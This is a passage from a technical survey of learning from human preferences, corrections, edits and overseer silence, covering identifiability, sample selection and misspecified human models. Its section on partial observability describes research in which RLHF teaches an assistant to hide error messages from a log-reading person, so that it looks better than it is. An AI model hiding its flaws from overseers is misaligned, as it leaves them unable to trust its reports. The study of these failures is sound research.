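Learners do not have to assume the logistic curve. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) assumes only that an annotator is more likely to prefer a response the more its reward exceeds the other's. The curve relating the two is the same for every comparison, but its shape is otherwise unknown. Econometricians call this a single-index model because the prompt and both responses affect the choice only through one number, the difference in reward.

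With only two responses per prompt, a learner could stretch the reward gaps and still fit the same choices by changing the curve that relates gaps to choice rates. A third response limits this freedom. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 73% of the time. These two gaps are equal whatever the curve, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. The rate at which A beats C then gives the curve's value at twice the original gap. The logistic curve predicts 88%, so a rate of 80% would rule it out. Kallus proves that if there are at least three responses and their gaps vary enough, the choices determine the reward up to one overall scale and a constant for each prompt.

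That is enough for some purposes. Kallus, for example, looks for the policy with the highest average reward within a fixed distance of the reference policy. The per-prompt constants do not affect which policy that is, and neither does the overall scale, because the distance is fixed.

In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, Kallus distorted the logistic curve as if half the choices came from people who favoured the first response by a fixed amount and half from people who favoured the second. As the distortion grew, DPO produced policies with lower reward. The best method at every level of distortion estimated the curve along with the policy. This shows that a learner need not know the curve in advance, but the method still assumes that the same curve applies to all comparisons. Annotators who are careful with short answers and careless with long ones would break that assumption.

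### Judging the reward or the decision

In tasks with several steps, annotators usually compare short clips of behaviour. Most methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, which Knox and colleagues call its partial return. They propose that people respond instead to regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. When actions have certain outcomes,

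regret = V(start) − [total reward in the clip + V(end)],

where V is again the value of a state.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step it takes to reach a goal, and two clips both start four steps away. In one clip the robot takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, because its regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, while the regret of the second is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4.

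The choice of preference model also changes what the learner can identify. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step raises all their totals equally, so the partial-return model predicts the same choices. But the constant can change which behaviour is best. For example, if it raises the reward per step from −1 to +1, the robot does best by never reaching the goal. Regret depends on the best behaviour, so it changes too. Knox and colleagues prove that if people compare clips by regret, with or without noise, unlimited comparisons of every possible pair identify the set of optimal policies, because the clips with zero regret rank highest and contain exactly the optimal actions.

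Comparisons based on regret identify what to do in the same environment but not the reward itself. In the small task with states A, B and C, action b has a regret of 0 and action c has a regret of 1 under both reward functions. The comparisons therefore cannot show which action is right once b and c swap destinations.

To see which model describes people better, the researchers collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The regret model predicted their choices better, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. This result is fairly convincing for this task, because the regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour and the researchers deliberately made this difficult in most positions. However, the researchers removed the data of participants who misunderstood the task, and the participants had learned the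 rewards beforehand as sums of money, which is training that annotators who judge a long conversation don't have.

### Several overseers, one score

RLHF usually pools the choices of many annotators and fits one set of scores. Suppose they compare three responses, A, B and C. In one population, half of the people rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In another, all six rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50:50 in both populations, so all three responses get the same score in both. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of the second. A developer who wants to offer a choice of two responses could drop B in the first population and still offer everyone their favourite, but in the second a third of people would lose theirs.

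*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week and the instructions the annotator received, so even a single overseer's choices can depend on hidden context.

When every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating the others. This ranking can differ from the majority preference. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Most annotators prefer A to B, but A beats each of the others 60% of the time, while B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, for an average of 70%. The fit therefore puts B first, although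 it would put A first if C were not among the responses.

The pooled score also doesn't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose leaving out the grant is worth 1 to each of the 80% of users who don't need it, and including it is worth 10 to each of the other 20%. Including it is better on average by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but if everyone picks the answer that suits them, leaving it out wins 80% of the comparisons. They also point out that annotators who understand how their choices are pooled have a reason to misreport their preferences.

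Their remedy is to estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset labelled under two sets of instructions, one asking annotators to prefer helpful responses and the other harmless ones. The method detected the conflict without information about which instructions applied. Penalising responses with a wide range of scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A wide range shows that information is missing from the input but does not identify that information.

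### Telling disagreement from indifference

An even split between two responses doesn't necessarily mean that annotators disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) compares three explanations that produce identical data when annotators are anonymous and have to pick one of the two.

| Reason for a 50:50 split | The same person answers twice | The person may decline to choose |
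|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choices vary at random | Answers differ half the time | Chooses |
| Two camps hold firm, opposite views | Answers never differ | Chooses |
| Nobody prefers either response | Answers differ half the time | Declines |

Asking the same people again can show whether they fall into camps. If they do, different people will disagree with each other more often than each person disagrees with their own earlier answer. Letting people decline to answer shows when they are indifferent. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a learner needs both kinds of data to tell random variation, camps and indifference apart in general. Each calls for a different response. A developer might average out random variation, offer each camp its own version, or ask for more information when nobody has a preference.

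Apart from the proofs, the only evidence comes from simulated data, and it is unclear how much data the method would need in practice. With the settings from the main simulation, the formula guarantees the right decision about one question only after about 9,000 repeated pairs of answers, although the method worked in simulation with no more than 64.

Even this richer data would not separate the two populations that ranked A, B and C, because in both, half the people firmly prefer one response in each pair and half firmly prefer the other. From pairwise answers, a learner can tell the populations apart only by linking each person's answers to different questions. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population, but only a third do in the second. Asking each person for a favourite among all three responses would also reveal the difference.

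Work by Chidambaram and colleagues supports this more generally. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises it as showing that pairwise choices can mix the preferences of hidden groups in ways that cannot be separated without more structure, which is a reason to collect three-way comparisons. Related methods estimate which group each annotator belongs to and train a separate policy for each group. These methods need some way to identify the groups, which anonymous pairwise choices may not provide.

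### Edits as three kinds of evidence

A user who edits a draft supplies a comparison without being asked. Misra and colleagues point out that the same edit can serve as three kinds of training data. The draft and the edited text form a preference pair, which suits DPO. The edited text is an example of what the user wants, which a model can imitate. The amount of editing is a penalty that a model can learn to reduce.

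Training a model to imitate a user's edited text assumes the text is close to ideal, which is wrong if the user fixed only the worst sentence. Measuring how bad a draft was by the number of changes assumes that bigger edits fix worse problems. Correcting one digit in an account number takes fewer changes than rewriting a greeting, though the digit may matter far more.

To justify the preference pair, Misra and colleagues assume what they call the balance equation:

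q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that the user turns draft y into y′, and π\* is the policy that best combines low editing costs with staying close to the reference policy. If π\* is three times as likely to write y′ as y, the user must be three times as likely to turn y into y′ as to turn y′ into y. Given a pair of texts, the agent may have written either one and the user changed it into the other. Comparing how likely these two cases are gives a Bradley–Terry model in which the text with the lower expected editing cost is more likely to be the user's edited version.

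This is a demanding assumption. Editing costs have an upper limit, so π\* gives nonzero probability to every text that the reference policy could write, including one with a misspelling. A user who always corrects that misspelling and never introduces it therefore violates the equation.

The Bradley–Terry formula is certain to hold when the chosen and rejected responses come from independent sources. An edited text depends on its draft, so Pukdee and colleagues warn that the formula may not suit such data. The two analyses are compatible, because independence is sufficient for the formula but not necessary. The balance equation also satisfies it, with h(y) equal to π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). Whether real edits fit the formula therefore depends on how people edit.

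Like other corrections, edits usually stay close to what they replace, so they tend to produce a poorly connected comparison graph. For example, a user who only fixes spelling never compares a formal email with a casual one. If the user leaves a draft unchanged, there is no comparison to record.

### How well learning from edits works

Misra and colleagues prove guarantees for all three uses. Imitation works best when users move the text most of the way to what they want, because its remaining error grows with the distance still left. DPO does not need large edits, but it needs the balance equation and comparisons that cover the relevant differences between texts. Learning from cost does not need the balance equation. It works best when the cost follows a simple pattern and the reference policy already produces good responses reasonably often.

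The researchers tested imitation and DPO on summaries and emails. A language model played the user, with a hidden list of preferences such as a professional greeting or a question-and-answer format. A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy the whole list, while a "weak" user applied only some of it each time. The researchers collected 20,000 edits for summaries and 10,000 for emails from each type of user. They then measured how much a strong user had to edit the trained model's drafts, relative to their length, so lower figures are better.

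| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one training objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

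Imitation lost almost all of its benefit on summaries when the training edits came from the weak user, as the theory predicts. DPO's results depended less on the type of user, but it did worse than no training on summaries with the strong user's edits. Combining the two in one objective gave by far the best summaries but did little for emails when the edits came from the weak user. The last method tries the three trained models on new requests and shifts toward whichever one's output needs the least editing. It was never the best method, but its largest shortfall from the best was very slightly smaller than that of any other method. The pattern was similar when a different language model played the user at test time.

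These results show that the three readings of an edit are not interchangeable and that combining them can help a great deal. They are weaker evidence about learning what people want. Each simulated user followed a fixed list, so a stable intended objective existed by design, and the test measured only how much editing remained. The researchers did not test learning from cost, and they leave a study with human users to future work, so it is not yet known how far people's edits depart from the balance equation.

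## What the overseer's silence shows

A user who sends a draft unchanged leaves no edit to learn from, and most of an agent's steps likewise receive no correction. A robot arm that updates its motion ten times a second takes 600 steps in a minute, and its overseer may push it once. Some learning algorithms discard the other 599 steps, while others count them all as approved. Whether either choice is reasonable depends on why the overseer did nothing.

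| Why there was no correction | What follows about the step |
|---|---|
| The overseer approved | It was at least as good as the corrections they considered |
| The flaw was too small to be worth the effort | Correcting it would have gained less than the effort cost |
| The overseer missed the flaw | Nothing about that flaw |
| Nobody was looking | Nothing |

Suppose the overseer corrects 5% of an agent's steps. The overseer may watch every step and catch every flaw, in which case 5% of the steps need correcting. Or the overseer may watch half the steps and catch half the flaws in those, in which case 20% need correcting, since 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. The correction rate is the same in both cases, although the second agent needs correcting four times as often.

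People miss flaws even when they are watching. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. The robot followed a script, so the researchers knew which trials would fail if nobody stepped in. One version was scripted to fail on a quarter of trials and the other on three quarters. Participants let about 3% of the scripted failures pass with one version and 11% with the other. The published rates fit the study's trial counts only if the figures for the two versions are swapped, so it is unclear which robot's failures people missed more often. Still, at least 93% of uncorrected trials in each group were scripted to succeed. Silence was fairly good evidence of success here, but the task was easy to judge and people had little else to do.

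### When a flaw is worth correcting

The usual way to model silence is with a threshold. Let L be the expected loss, meaning how much worse the overseer thinks things will go if they let the agent carry on than if they step in. Let c be the cost of stepping in. The overseer intervenes when L is greater than c. People are not perfectly consistent, so a more realistic version makes intervention more likely as L rises:

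P(intervene) = Φ((L − c) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1, and σ measures how erratic the overseer is. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) uses a model of this kind, in which the overseer has to decide before the robot moves. L therefore compares the person's own action with what they expect the robot to do, so someone who wrongly expects the arm to turn in time will stay silent.

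A learner cannot separate the size of a loss from the cost of intervening by observing interventions alone. A loss of 3 with a cost of 2 and σ = 1 gives an intervention rate of Φ(1), or 84%. Multiplying all three numbers by ten gives the same rate, and so does reducing the loss to 2 and the cost to 1 with σ unchanged. If the learner knew of steps where the loss was zero, it could infer c/σ from the intervention rate there, but not the overall scale.

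In the cup example, suppose the overseer wants the cup 20 cm from the laptop, each centimetre closer adds a loss of w, and they step in whenever the distance falls below 12 cm. The loss at that point is 8w, so c, the effort of pushing the arm, is 8w. An overseer with w = 1 and c = 8 behaves exactly like one with w = 10 and c = 80, who cares more about the laptop but finds the arm harder to push.

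The learner can still make some predictions despite this ambiguity. If a lighter arm halves the effort of pushing, both overseers will start to step in at 16 cm. If a new handle reduces the effort by 4 units, the first will step in at 16 cm and the second at 12.4 cm, so the learner cannot predict the effect. The learner may also be able to infer trade-offs between features. If the same overseer steps in when the cup tilts by more than 20 degrees, then 8 cm of lost clearance is as bad as 20 degrees of tilt, provided that correcting a tilt takes the same effort as correcting a distance.

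The corrections can supply the missing scale. In *MILE*, the person is more likely to choose better actions, with probabilities given by the same formula as in dynamic discrete choice, so the variation in their corrective actions fixes the unit of value. In principle, the learner could then estimate c and σ in that unit, but Korkmaz and Bıyık set both by hand for each task because the scale of the policies' log-probabilities varies. They use c = 150 and σ = 200 for pressing a button, and c = 60 and σ = 75 for opening a drawer. With the first pair, the intervention formula predicts an intervention 23% of the time even when the robot's expected action is as good as the person's own. These settings are useful for training, but they do not measure anyone's effort.

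Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, avoid the problem by learning less. They give every state and action a cost Q and impose three conditions:

- Q ≤ B for steps that the overseer let pass.
- Q > B for the steps just before a takeover.
- During a takeover, the overseer's action has a lower Q than the alternatives.

The threshold B can be any number and is set to zero. Apart from the takeovers, the learner finds only the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. That is enough for an agent that aims to avoid interventions. But the conditions do not distinguish a perfect step from a barely tolerable one, and an agent whose overseer corrects only large losses may settle for behaviour that is barely acceptable.

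### Steps that nobody reviewed

A threshold gives no information about steps the overseer never saw. Economists call this problem sample selection. Surveys record wages only for people who have jobs, and those people might differ from everyone else in what they could earn. In the 1970s James Heckman proposed modelling the decision to work together with the wage, so that hidden influences could affect both. Convincing estimates usually need something that changes whether a wage is observed without changing the wage itself. For an overseer, this might be a shift rota that sets when they watch but does not affect how well the agent performs.

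Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, first asks what the data show without any such assumption. The share of actions that an overseer would correct if they reviewed everything is

P(correct) = P(correct | reviewed) × P(reviewed) + P(correct | not reviewed) × P(not reviewed).

Every term can be estimated from the data except P(correct | not reviewed), the probability that an unreviewed action needed correcting, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose an overseer reviews 40% of actions and corrects 10% of those, or 4% of all actions. The share of all actions that needed correcting is then 4% if none of the unreviewed actions did, and 4% + 60% = 64% if all of them did. A learner that treats every uncorrected action as approved would count 96% of actions as approved, although the overseer reviewed and passed only 36%.

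As with the survey of food budgets, more data of the same kind would not narrow this interval, but assumptions can.

| Assumption about the unreviewed actions | Share the overseer would correct |
|---|---|
| None | 4% to 64% |
| They need correcting no more often than the reviewed ones | 4% to 10% |
| They need correcting at least as often as the reviewed ones | 10% to 64% |
| Review is unrelated to quality | 10% |

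The second row suits an overseer who looks when something seems wrong, and the third suits one who checks short, easy outputs and skips the long ones. The last row gives a single number, but Manski points out that the data cannot refute an assumption of this kind, because they contain nothing about the missing outcomes. He calls the general trade-off a law of decreasing credibility, in which stronger assumptions give sharper but less believable conclusions.

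A learner can make the last assumption more plausible by applying it within groups of similar actions. Suppose half of the arm's actions happen near the laptop, where the overseer reviews 70% and corrects 11% of those. Elsewhere, the overseer reviews 10% and corrects 3% of those. Overall, the overseer still reviews 40% of actions and corrects 10% of the ones reviewed. But if review is unrelated to quality within each area, the share of all actions that need correcting is the average of 11% and 3%, which is 7%. The overall 10% is too high because the overseer reviews more of the actions in the harder area.

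A random audit lets the designer estimate how often the overseer would correct unreviewed actions instead of assuming a rate. Suppose the designer draws 500 of the unreviewed actions at random and the overseer corrects 30 of them, or 6%. The estimate for all actions becomes 4% + 0.6 × 6% = 7.6%, give or take about 1.2 percentage points. The remaining uncertainty is sampling error, which a larger audit would reduce. Even a small random audit is therefore more useful for this purpose than a huge record of reviews that the overseer chose to make.

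An audit only rules out the possibility that nobody was looking. The auditor can still miss a flaw or decide it isn't worth fixing. If people look harder during an audit than they normally would, the result also reflects a stricter standard than the other corrections do.

### What the timing of a correction adds

When an overseer watches throughout, the moment they step in separates behaviour they tolerated from behaviour they did not. To test whether this information helps, Spencer and colleagues taught a small robot car to turn right and compared their method with HG-DAgger, which learns only from what the person does after taking over.

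| | Expert Intervention Learning | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Total time steps before it reliably avoided collisions | 1,120 | 560 |
| Time steps with the person driving | 311 | 223 |
| Jerkiness of the final policy (human driver: 0.011) | 0.014 | 0.022 |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions sooner but ended up weaving. Takeovers consist largely of sharp recoveries, so a learner trained only on them has little evidence that smooth driving is acceptable. The stretches without takeovers supplied that evidence. Spencer and colleagues also prove that a learner can copy recoveries perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly at avoiding the situations that require them.

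However, their overseer had instructions to intervene as consistently as possible. In a separate simulation with an inconsistent overseer, both methods levelled off below the performance they might have reached. In further simulations that varied the threshold for intervening, an intermediate threshold worked best. An overseer who stepped in too readily kept the car from making instructive mistakes, and one who waited too long gave it little to learn from.

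Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, MILE, also learns from the steps without interventions, using the probability that its model assigns to silence. On a real robot that had to fit a block through a hole, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while methods that mainly imitate people's actions barely improved. In a study with ten participants, it predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds or a rule that always predicted silence. The model uses only the current state, though, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see how a problem develops.

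Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found that people do seem to judge longer stretches of behaviour. They recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, about 200,000 steps in all. They trained a separate policy to do each task well and used it to score every moment. Relative to the best available action, the robot's actions were about as good when people stepped in as when they did not. The difference was that the robot's prospects had stalled or worsened over the steps before an intervention.

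This is evidence against models that compare the loss from a single action with a threshold. *RLIF* (2023), for example, includes a simulated overseer who intervenes with a fixed probability whenever the agent's action is worse than the expert's by more than a set amount. Teegavarapu and colleagues instead make intervention depend on whether progress over a recent period has fallen below a threshold. With simulated overseers of this kind, six learning algorithms ranked in exactly the same order as they did with real people, and the alternatives matched less well. But the test was small, with eight people and six algorithms, and the researchers tuned their model on human data. The scores also measured only success at the assigned task, not anything else a participant cared about.

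The finding does not rule out every kind of threshold. An overseer might step in when the expected loss from letting the robot continue becomes too large, and a lack of progress could be what convinces them that it has. But the finding changes what the learner should conclude when the overseer does not intervene, because the overseer may dislike the step and still be giving the robot time to recover.

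In a larger dataset, 120 people supervised a robot arm over 7,435 episodes and made 3,585 corrections. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used it to test whether the timing of corrections reveals where a person wants the arm to go. Timing improved the learner's estimate when the learner was otherwise given only where the person grasped the arm and how they began to move it, except when the analysis included corrections made at the very end of a motion. Timing added nothing once the learner was given where the person let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the goal.

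### Learning from when and how people correct

In a later study, Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 corrections from the same 120 people to learn functions that score the robot's behaviour. They trained one set of models on how people corrected the robot, assuming the corrected motion was better than the motion it replaced. They trained another on when people corrected it, assuming that the robot's behaviour before the correction either got steadily worse or improved and then got worse.

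Nobody can observe the values these people held, so the researchers used two proxy tasks. In goal inference, the model inferred where the shape belonged, and its error was the KL divergence between its estimate and a distribution centred on the correct place. In forecasting, it predicted how many seconds remained before the person would intervene. The figures come from the runs the researchers used to choose their models' settings, and lower values are better.

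| What the model learned from | Goal error | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| How: each point of the correction beats the matching point of the plan | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| How: the whole correction beats the rest of the plan | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| When: behaviour gets steadily worse | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| When: behaviour improves, then gets worse | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

The way people corrected helped most with inferring the goal, and the timing of their corrections helped most with forecasting. But the steady-decline model also inferred goals well, and in the final comparison, a model that combined both sources was not significantly better at inferring goals than either of the two best single-source models. On both tasks, the combined model beat a version of MILE that the researchers had adapted to learn values. It also worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in its training data.

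Success at either task does not show that a model has found what people value. A model can locate the right hole without inferring how much the person cares about speed or smoothness, and it can predict an intervention from signs of impatience without identifying the cause. The researchers also used the correct goals during training, which should make goal inference easier. All 876 trials contained a correction, so the results provide little evidence about how to interpret a trial that a person watched to the end without stepping in.

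### Judging from a partial view

Even an attentive overseer may see only part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse comparisons made by such an overseer, who forms a belief about which trajectories could have produced the observations and judges the average total reward, or return, under that belief.

Suppose a camera shows the robot arm leaving with the cup and arriving with it, but doesn't show the arm passing the laptop. A clean trip and a trip that drips coffee on the keyboard look the same to the overseer, who considers them equally likely. Sometimes the arm drops the cup in full view of the camera.

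| Objective | Clean trip | Dripping trip | Average for an arrival | Visible drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the keyboard dry | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Get the keyboard wet | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Under either objective, the overseer compares 5 with 0 and prefers an arrival to a drop by the same margin. Observing the overseer therefore can't distinguish the two objectives, even though they call for opposite behaviour beside the laptop.

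In general, let G list the return of every trajectory, and let B be a matrix with one row for each possible observation, containing the probabilities the overseer assigns to the trajectories given that observation. The overseer's judgements are then B · G, and adding any G′ for which B · G′ = 0 leaves them unchanged. In the example, the row for an arrival is (0.5, 0.5) for the two trips, so G′ = (−10, 10) averages to zero. These changes form the kernel of B, written ker B.

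There is a second condition, because returns have to come from rewards for individual states. Let Γ be the matrix that adds up the rewards along each trajectory, and im Γ the set of returns it can produce. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the overseer's beliefs and choices, a return function G̃ fits the data exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + k, where G′ belongs to ker B ∩ im Γ

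and k is any constant. The intersection is the ambiguity that remains. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine every return up to one shared constant. For example, if other footage showed the keyboard getting wet, the overseer's choices about that footage would fix the reward for a wet keyboard, and the two objectives would no longer be equivalent. Unlike potential shaping, changes in ker B ∩ im Γ can reverse which behaviour is best.

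Standard RLHF creates a further problem because it treats the overseer's judgement as if they had seen everything. It therefore rewards trajectories for how good they look. Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which this can go wrong, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy increases the average amount by which the overseer overestimates its return, and it looks better as a result.
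- **Overjustification:** the policy reduces the average amount by which the overseer underestimates its return, but its true return falls.

At least one of them must occur if each trajectory always produces the same observations, the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not the one that looks best. The reason is short. For any policy,

apparent return − true return = average overestimate − average underestimate.

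The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best policy, so the left side is larger for it. The right side can be larger only if the overestimate is larger or the underestimate is smaller.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" gives two examples in which an assistant installs software while a person reads the log. In the first, the assistant can hide error messages. If the person is not suspicious enough of a log without errors, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide them, a failure called deceptive inflation. In the second, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the person is too suspicious of the missing message, the assistant learns to produce a long log that the person would rather not read, a failure called overjustification. Corrections carry a similar risk, because an agent trained to receive fewer of them can succeed by fixing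 its flaws or by making them harder to see.

Accounting for the overseer's limited view can help. Lang and colleagues gave the learner a simulated person's exact beliefs in four versions of these examples, and it found the best policy in three of them, whereas standard RLHF found it in none. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding errors because the remaining ambiguity allowed it. They attribute one of the successes to luck, since the theory predicted ambiguity there too. The tasks were tiny, and real people's beliefs would be much harder to specify than a simulated person's. Lang and colleagues also cite 2024 experiments on language models by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback from evaluators with limited information or time led to deceptive behaviour.

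Other remedies change what the overseer can see. Lang and colleagues suggest letting people question the agent about what it did, although nobody yet knows how to guarantee truthful answers. They also suggest combining many judgements from partial views, which are easier to collect, with a few from full views. Random audits could provide the full views, but only if the auditor can see more than the original overseer could, because someone who reads the same log with the same beliefs will make the same judgements.

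## When the agent's model of the overseer is wrong

To learn from a correction, an agent needs a rule that links the overseer's objective to their behaviour. It might assume that every correction is an improvement, or that people step in when the expected loss exceeds the effort of correcting. Earlier sections covered errors in parts of this rule, such as a wrong guess about the choice set, a partial view of events, or noise with an unknown distribution. But behaviour alone cannot confirm even the basic rule, and assuming a different one can reverse the inferred objective.

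### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness. An observer sees only the policy π, and a pair fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

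Suppose an overseer always pushes the cup-carrying arm away from the laptop. Three very different pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward for pushing | Reward for leaving the arm alone | What the overseer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | The cup away from the laptop |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | The cup near the laptop |
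| Indifferent: pushes whatever the reward is | 0 | 0 | Nothing in particular |

Every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and returns that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an agent does, the agent's regret is at least half of the greatest possible under some reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

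Moving the laptop helped distinguish "keep away from the laptop" from "keep away from the edge", but it does not help here. A person who always chooses the best plan for R behaves the same at every table as a person who always chooses the worst plan for −R.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the intended one

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

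Running a planner on a reward function gives the policy, so a program for any fitting pair is almost a program for the policy, and no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra lines of code can turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. For the rational pair, those lines give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then add a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. All three pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

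A believable account of a real person also has to record which actions were mistakes and how large each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that such details make the intended pair more complex than the three in the table. They support this with evidence that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person.

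Simplicity would fail even if the conjecture were false. Negating both the planner and the reward function gives a pair that fits equally well and is almost the same length, so simplicity can't be used to tell whether the overseer wants the cup away from the laptop or next to it. These results assume a programming language in which operations such as changing a sign are short, as in ordinary languages.

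### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People often agree about one another's motives, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because no amount of observed behaviour can establish them. Methods that learn from corrections usually assume that a correction makes things better by the overseer's own standards. This assumption excludes the anti-rational and indifferent planners, but only because the designer chose to make it.

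Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls a bet from Bob at poker. The call looks the same whether she wants his money or wants to flatter him by losing. Her reasoning would show which she wants: the money if she called because she thought her cards were probably better than his, or to lose if she called because his confident play convinced her that he would win. But to read that reasoning, an observer would first have to work out what the steps in her brain represent.

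A more practical approach is to watch people do tasks whose objective the learner already knows. If an experimenter asks participants to make a robot arm carry a cup low over a table, their pushes show how they correct the arm, for instance whether they overshoot. The learner can use this to interpret pushes in other tasks, as long as people plan the same way in them.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this approach with demonstrations. One method trained a neural network as the planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. A second method, which had no known rewards, began with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The simulated demonstrators moved around small grids with seven rewarded squares. Some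 were short-sighted, some were overconfident, and half also made random errors. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards, averaged over twelve kinds of demonstrator.

| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assumed one who takes better actions more often | 79.7% |
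| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| The same, without the near-optimal start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but only with some outside information about the demonstrator. The version in the last row shows the ambiguity between planner and reward in practice. When the demonstrator was optimal, it predicted actions in new grids better than any other version, with 72% accuracy against 64% for the version with the near-optimal start, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless.

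A drawback of the neural network was that it planned only approximately. Shah and colleagues compared it with an exact planning method that assumed the demonstrator was optimal. When demonstrators made no random errors, the exact method did better than the learned planners, whatever the demonstrator's bias. It collected 98% of the maximum reward when the demonstrator was optimal, but as little as 9% for some demonstrators who made random errors. The researchers conclude that learners need a middle ground between assuming a particular bias and learning everything from data. Their demonstrators were all simulated, and each used the same planner in every task, which real people may not do.

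### How wrong the model can be

No model of human behaviour is perfect, so it matters how quickly the inferred objective becomes less accurate as the model does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025), a doctoral thesis that draws on two papers with Alessandro Abate, gives necessary and sufficient conditions on how far a person's policy may depart from each standard model before that model leads to faulty conclusions about the reward.

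The choice formula from the section on tasks with many steps shows why a learner can tolerate some errors in its model of the overseer but not others. A learner using the formula ranks the actions in each state by how often the overseer chooses them. If the overseer chooses the best action most often, the learner will identify it, whatever causes the overseer's mistakes. Suppose b is better than c by 1, and the overseer is twice as erratic as the learner assumes. The overseer then chooses b 62% of the time, and the learner infers a gap of only 0.5 but still ranks b above c.

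A mistake about the overseer's foresight can do more damage. Suppose b earns 1 immediately, while c earns nothing until a reward of 2 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, c is better, by 1.8 to 1. A short-sighted overseer with a discount factor of 0.4 values c at only 0.8 and chooses b 55% of the time. If the learner knows all the other rewards but assumes the overseer's discount factor is 0.9, it mistakes short-sightedness for a weaker preference for the later reward, which it estimates at about 0.89 rather than 2, and it recommends b.

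Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a simulated person looks at most four steps ahead and chooses a nearby reward without noticing a distant one. A learner that assumes the person saw both rewards concludes that the nearby one can't be much smaller than the distant one. In simulations, a wrong model of the person harmed inference far more than biases the learner knew about.

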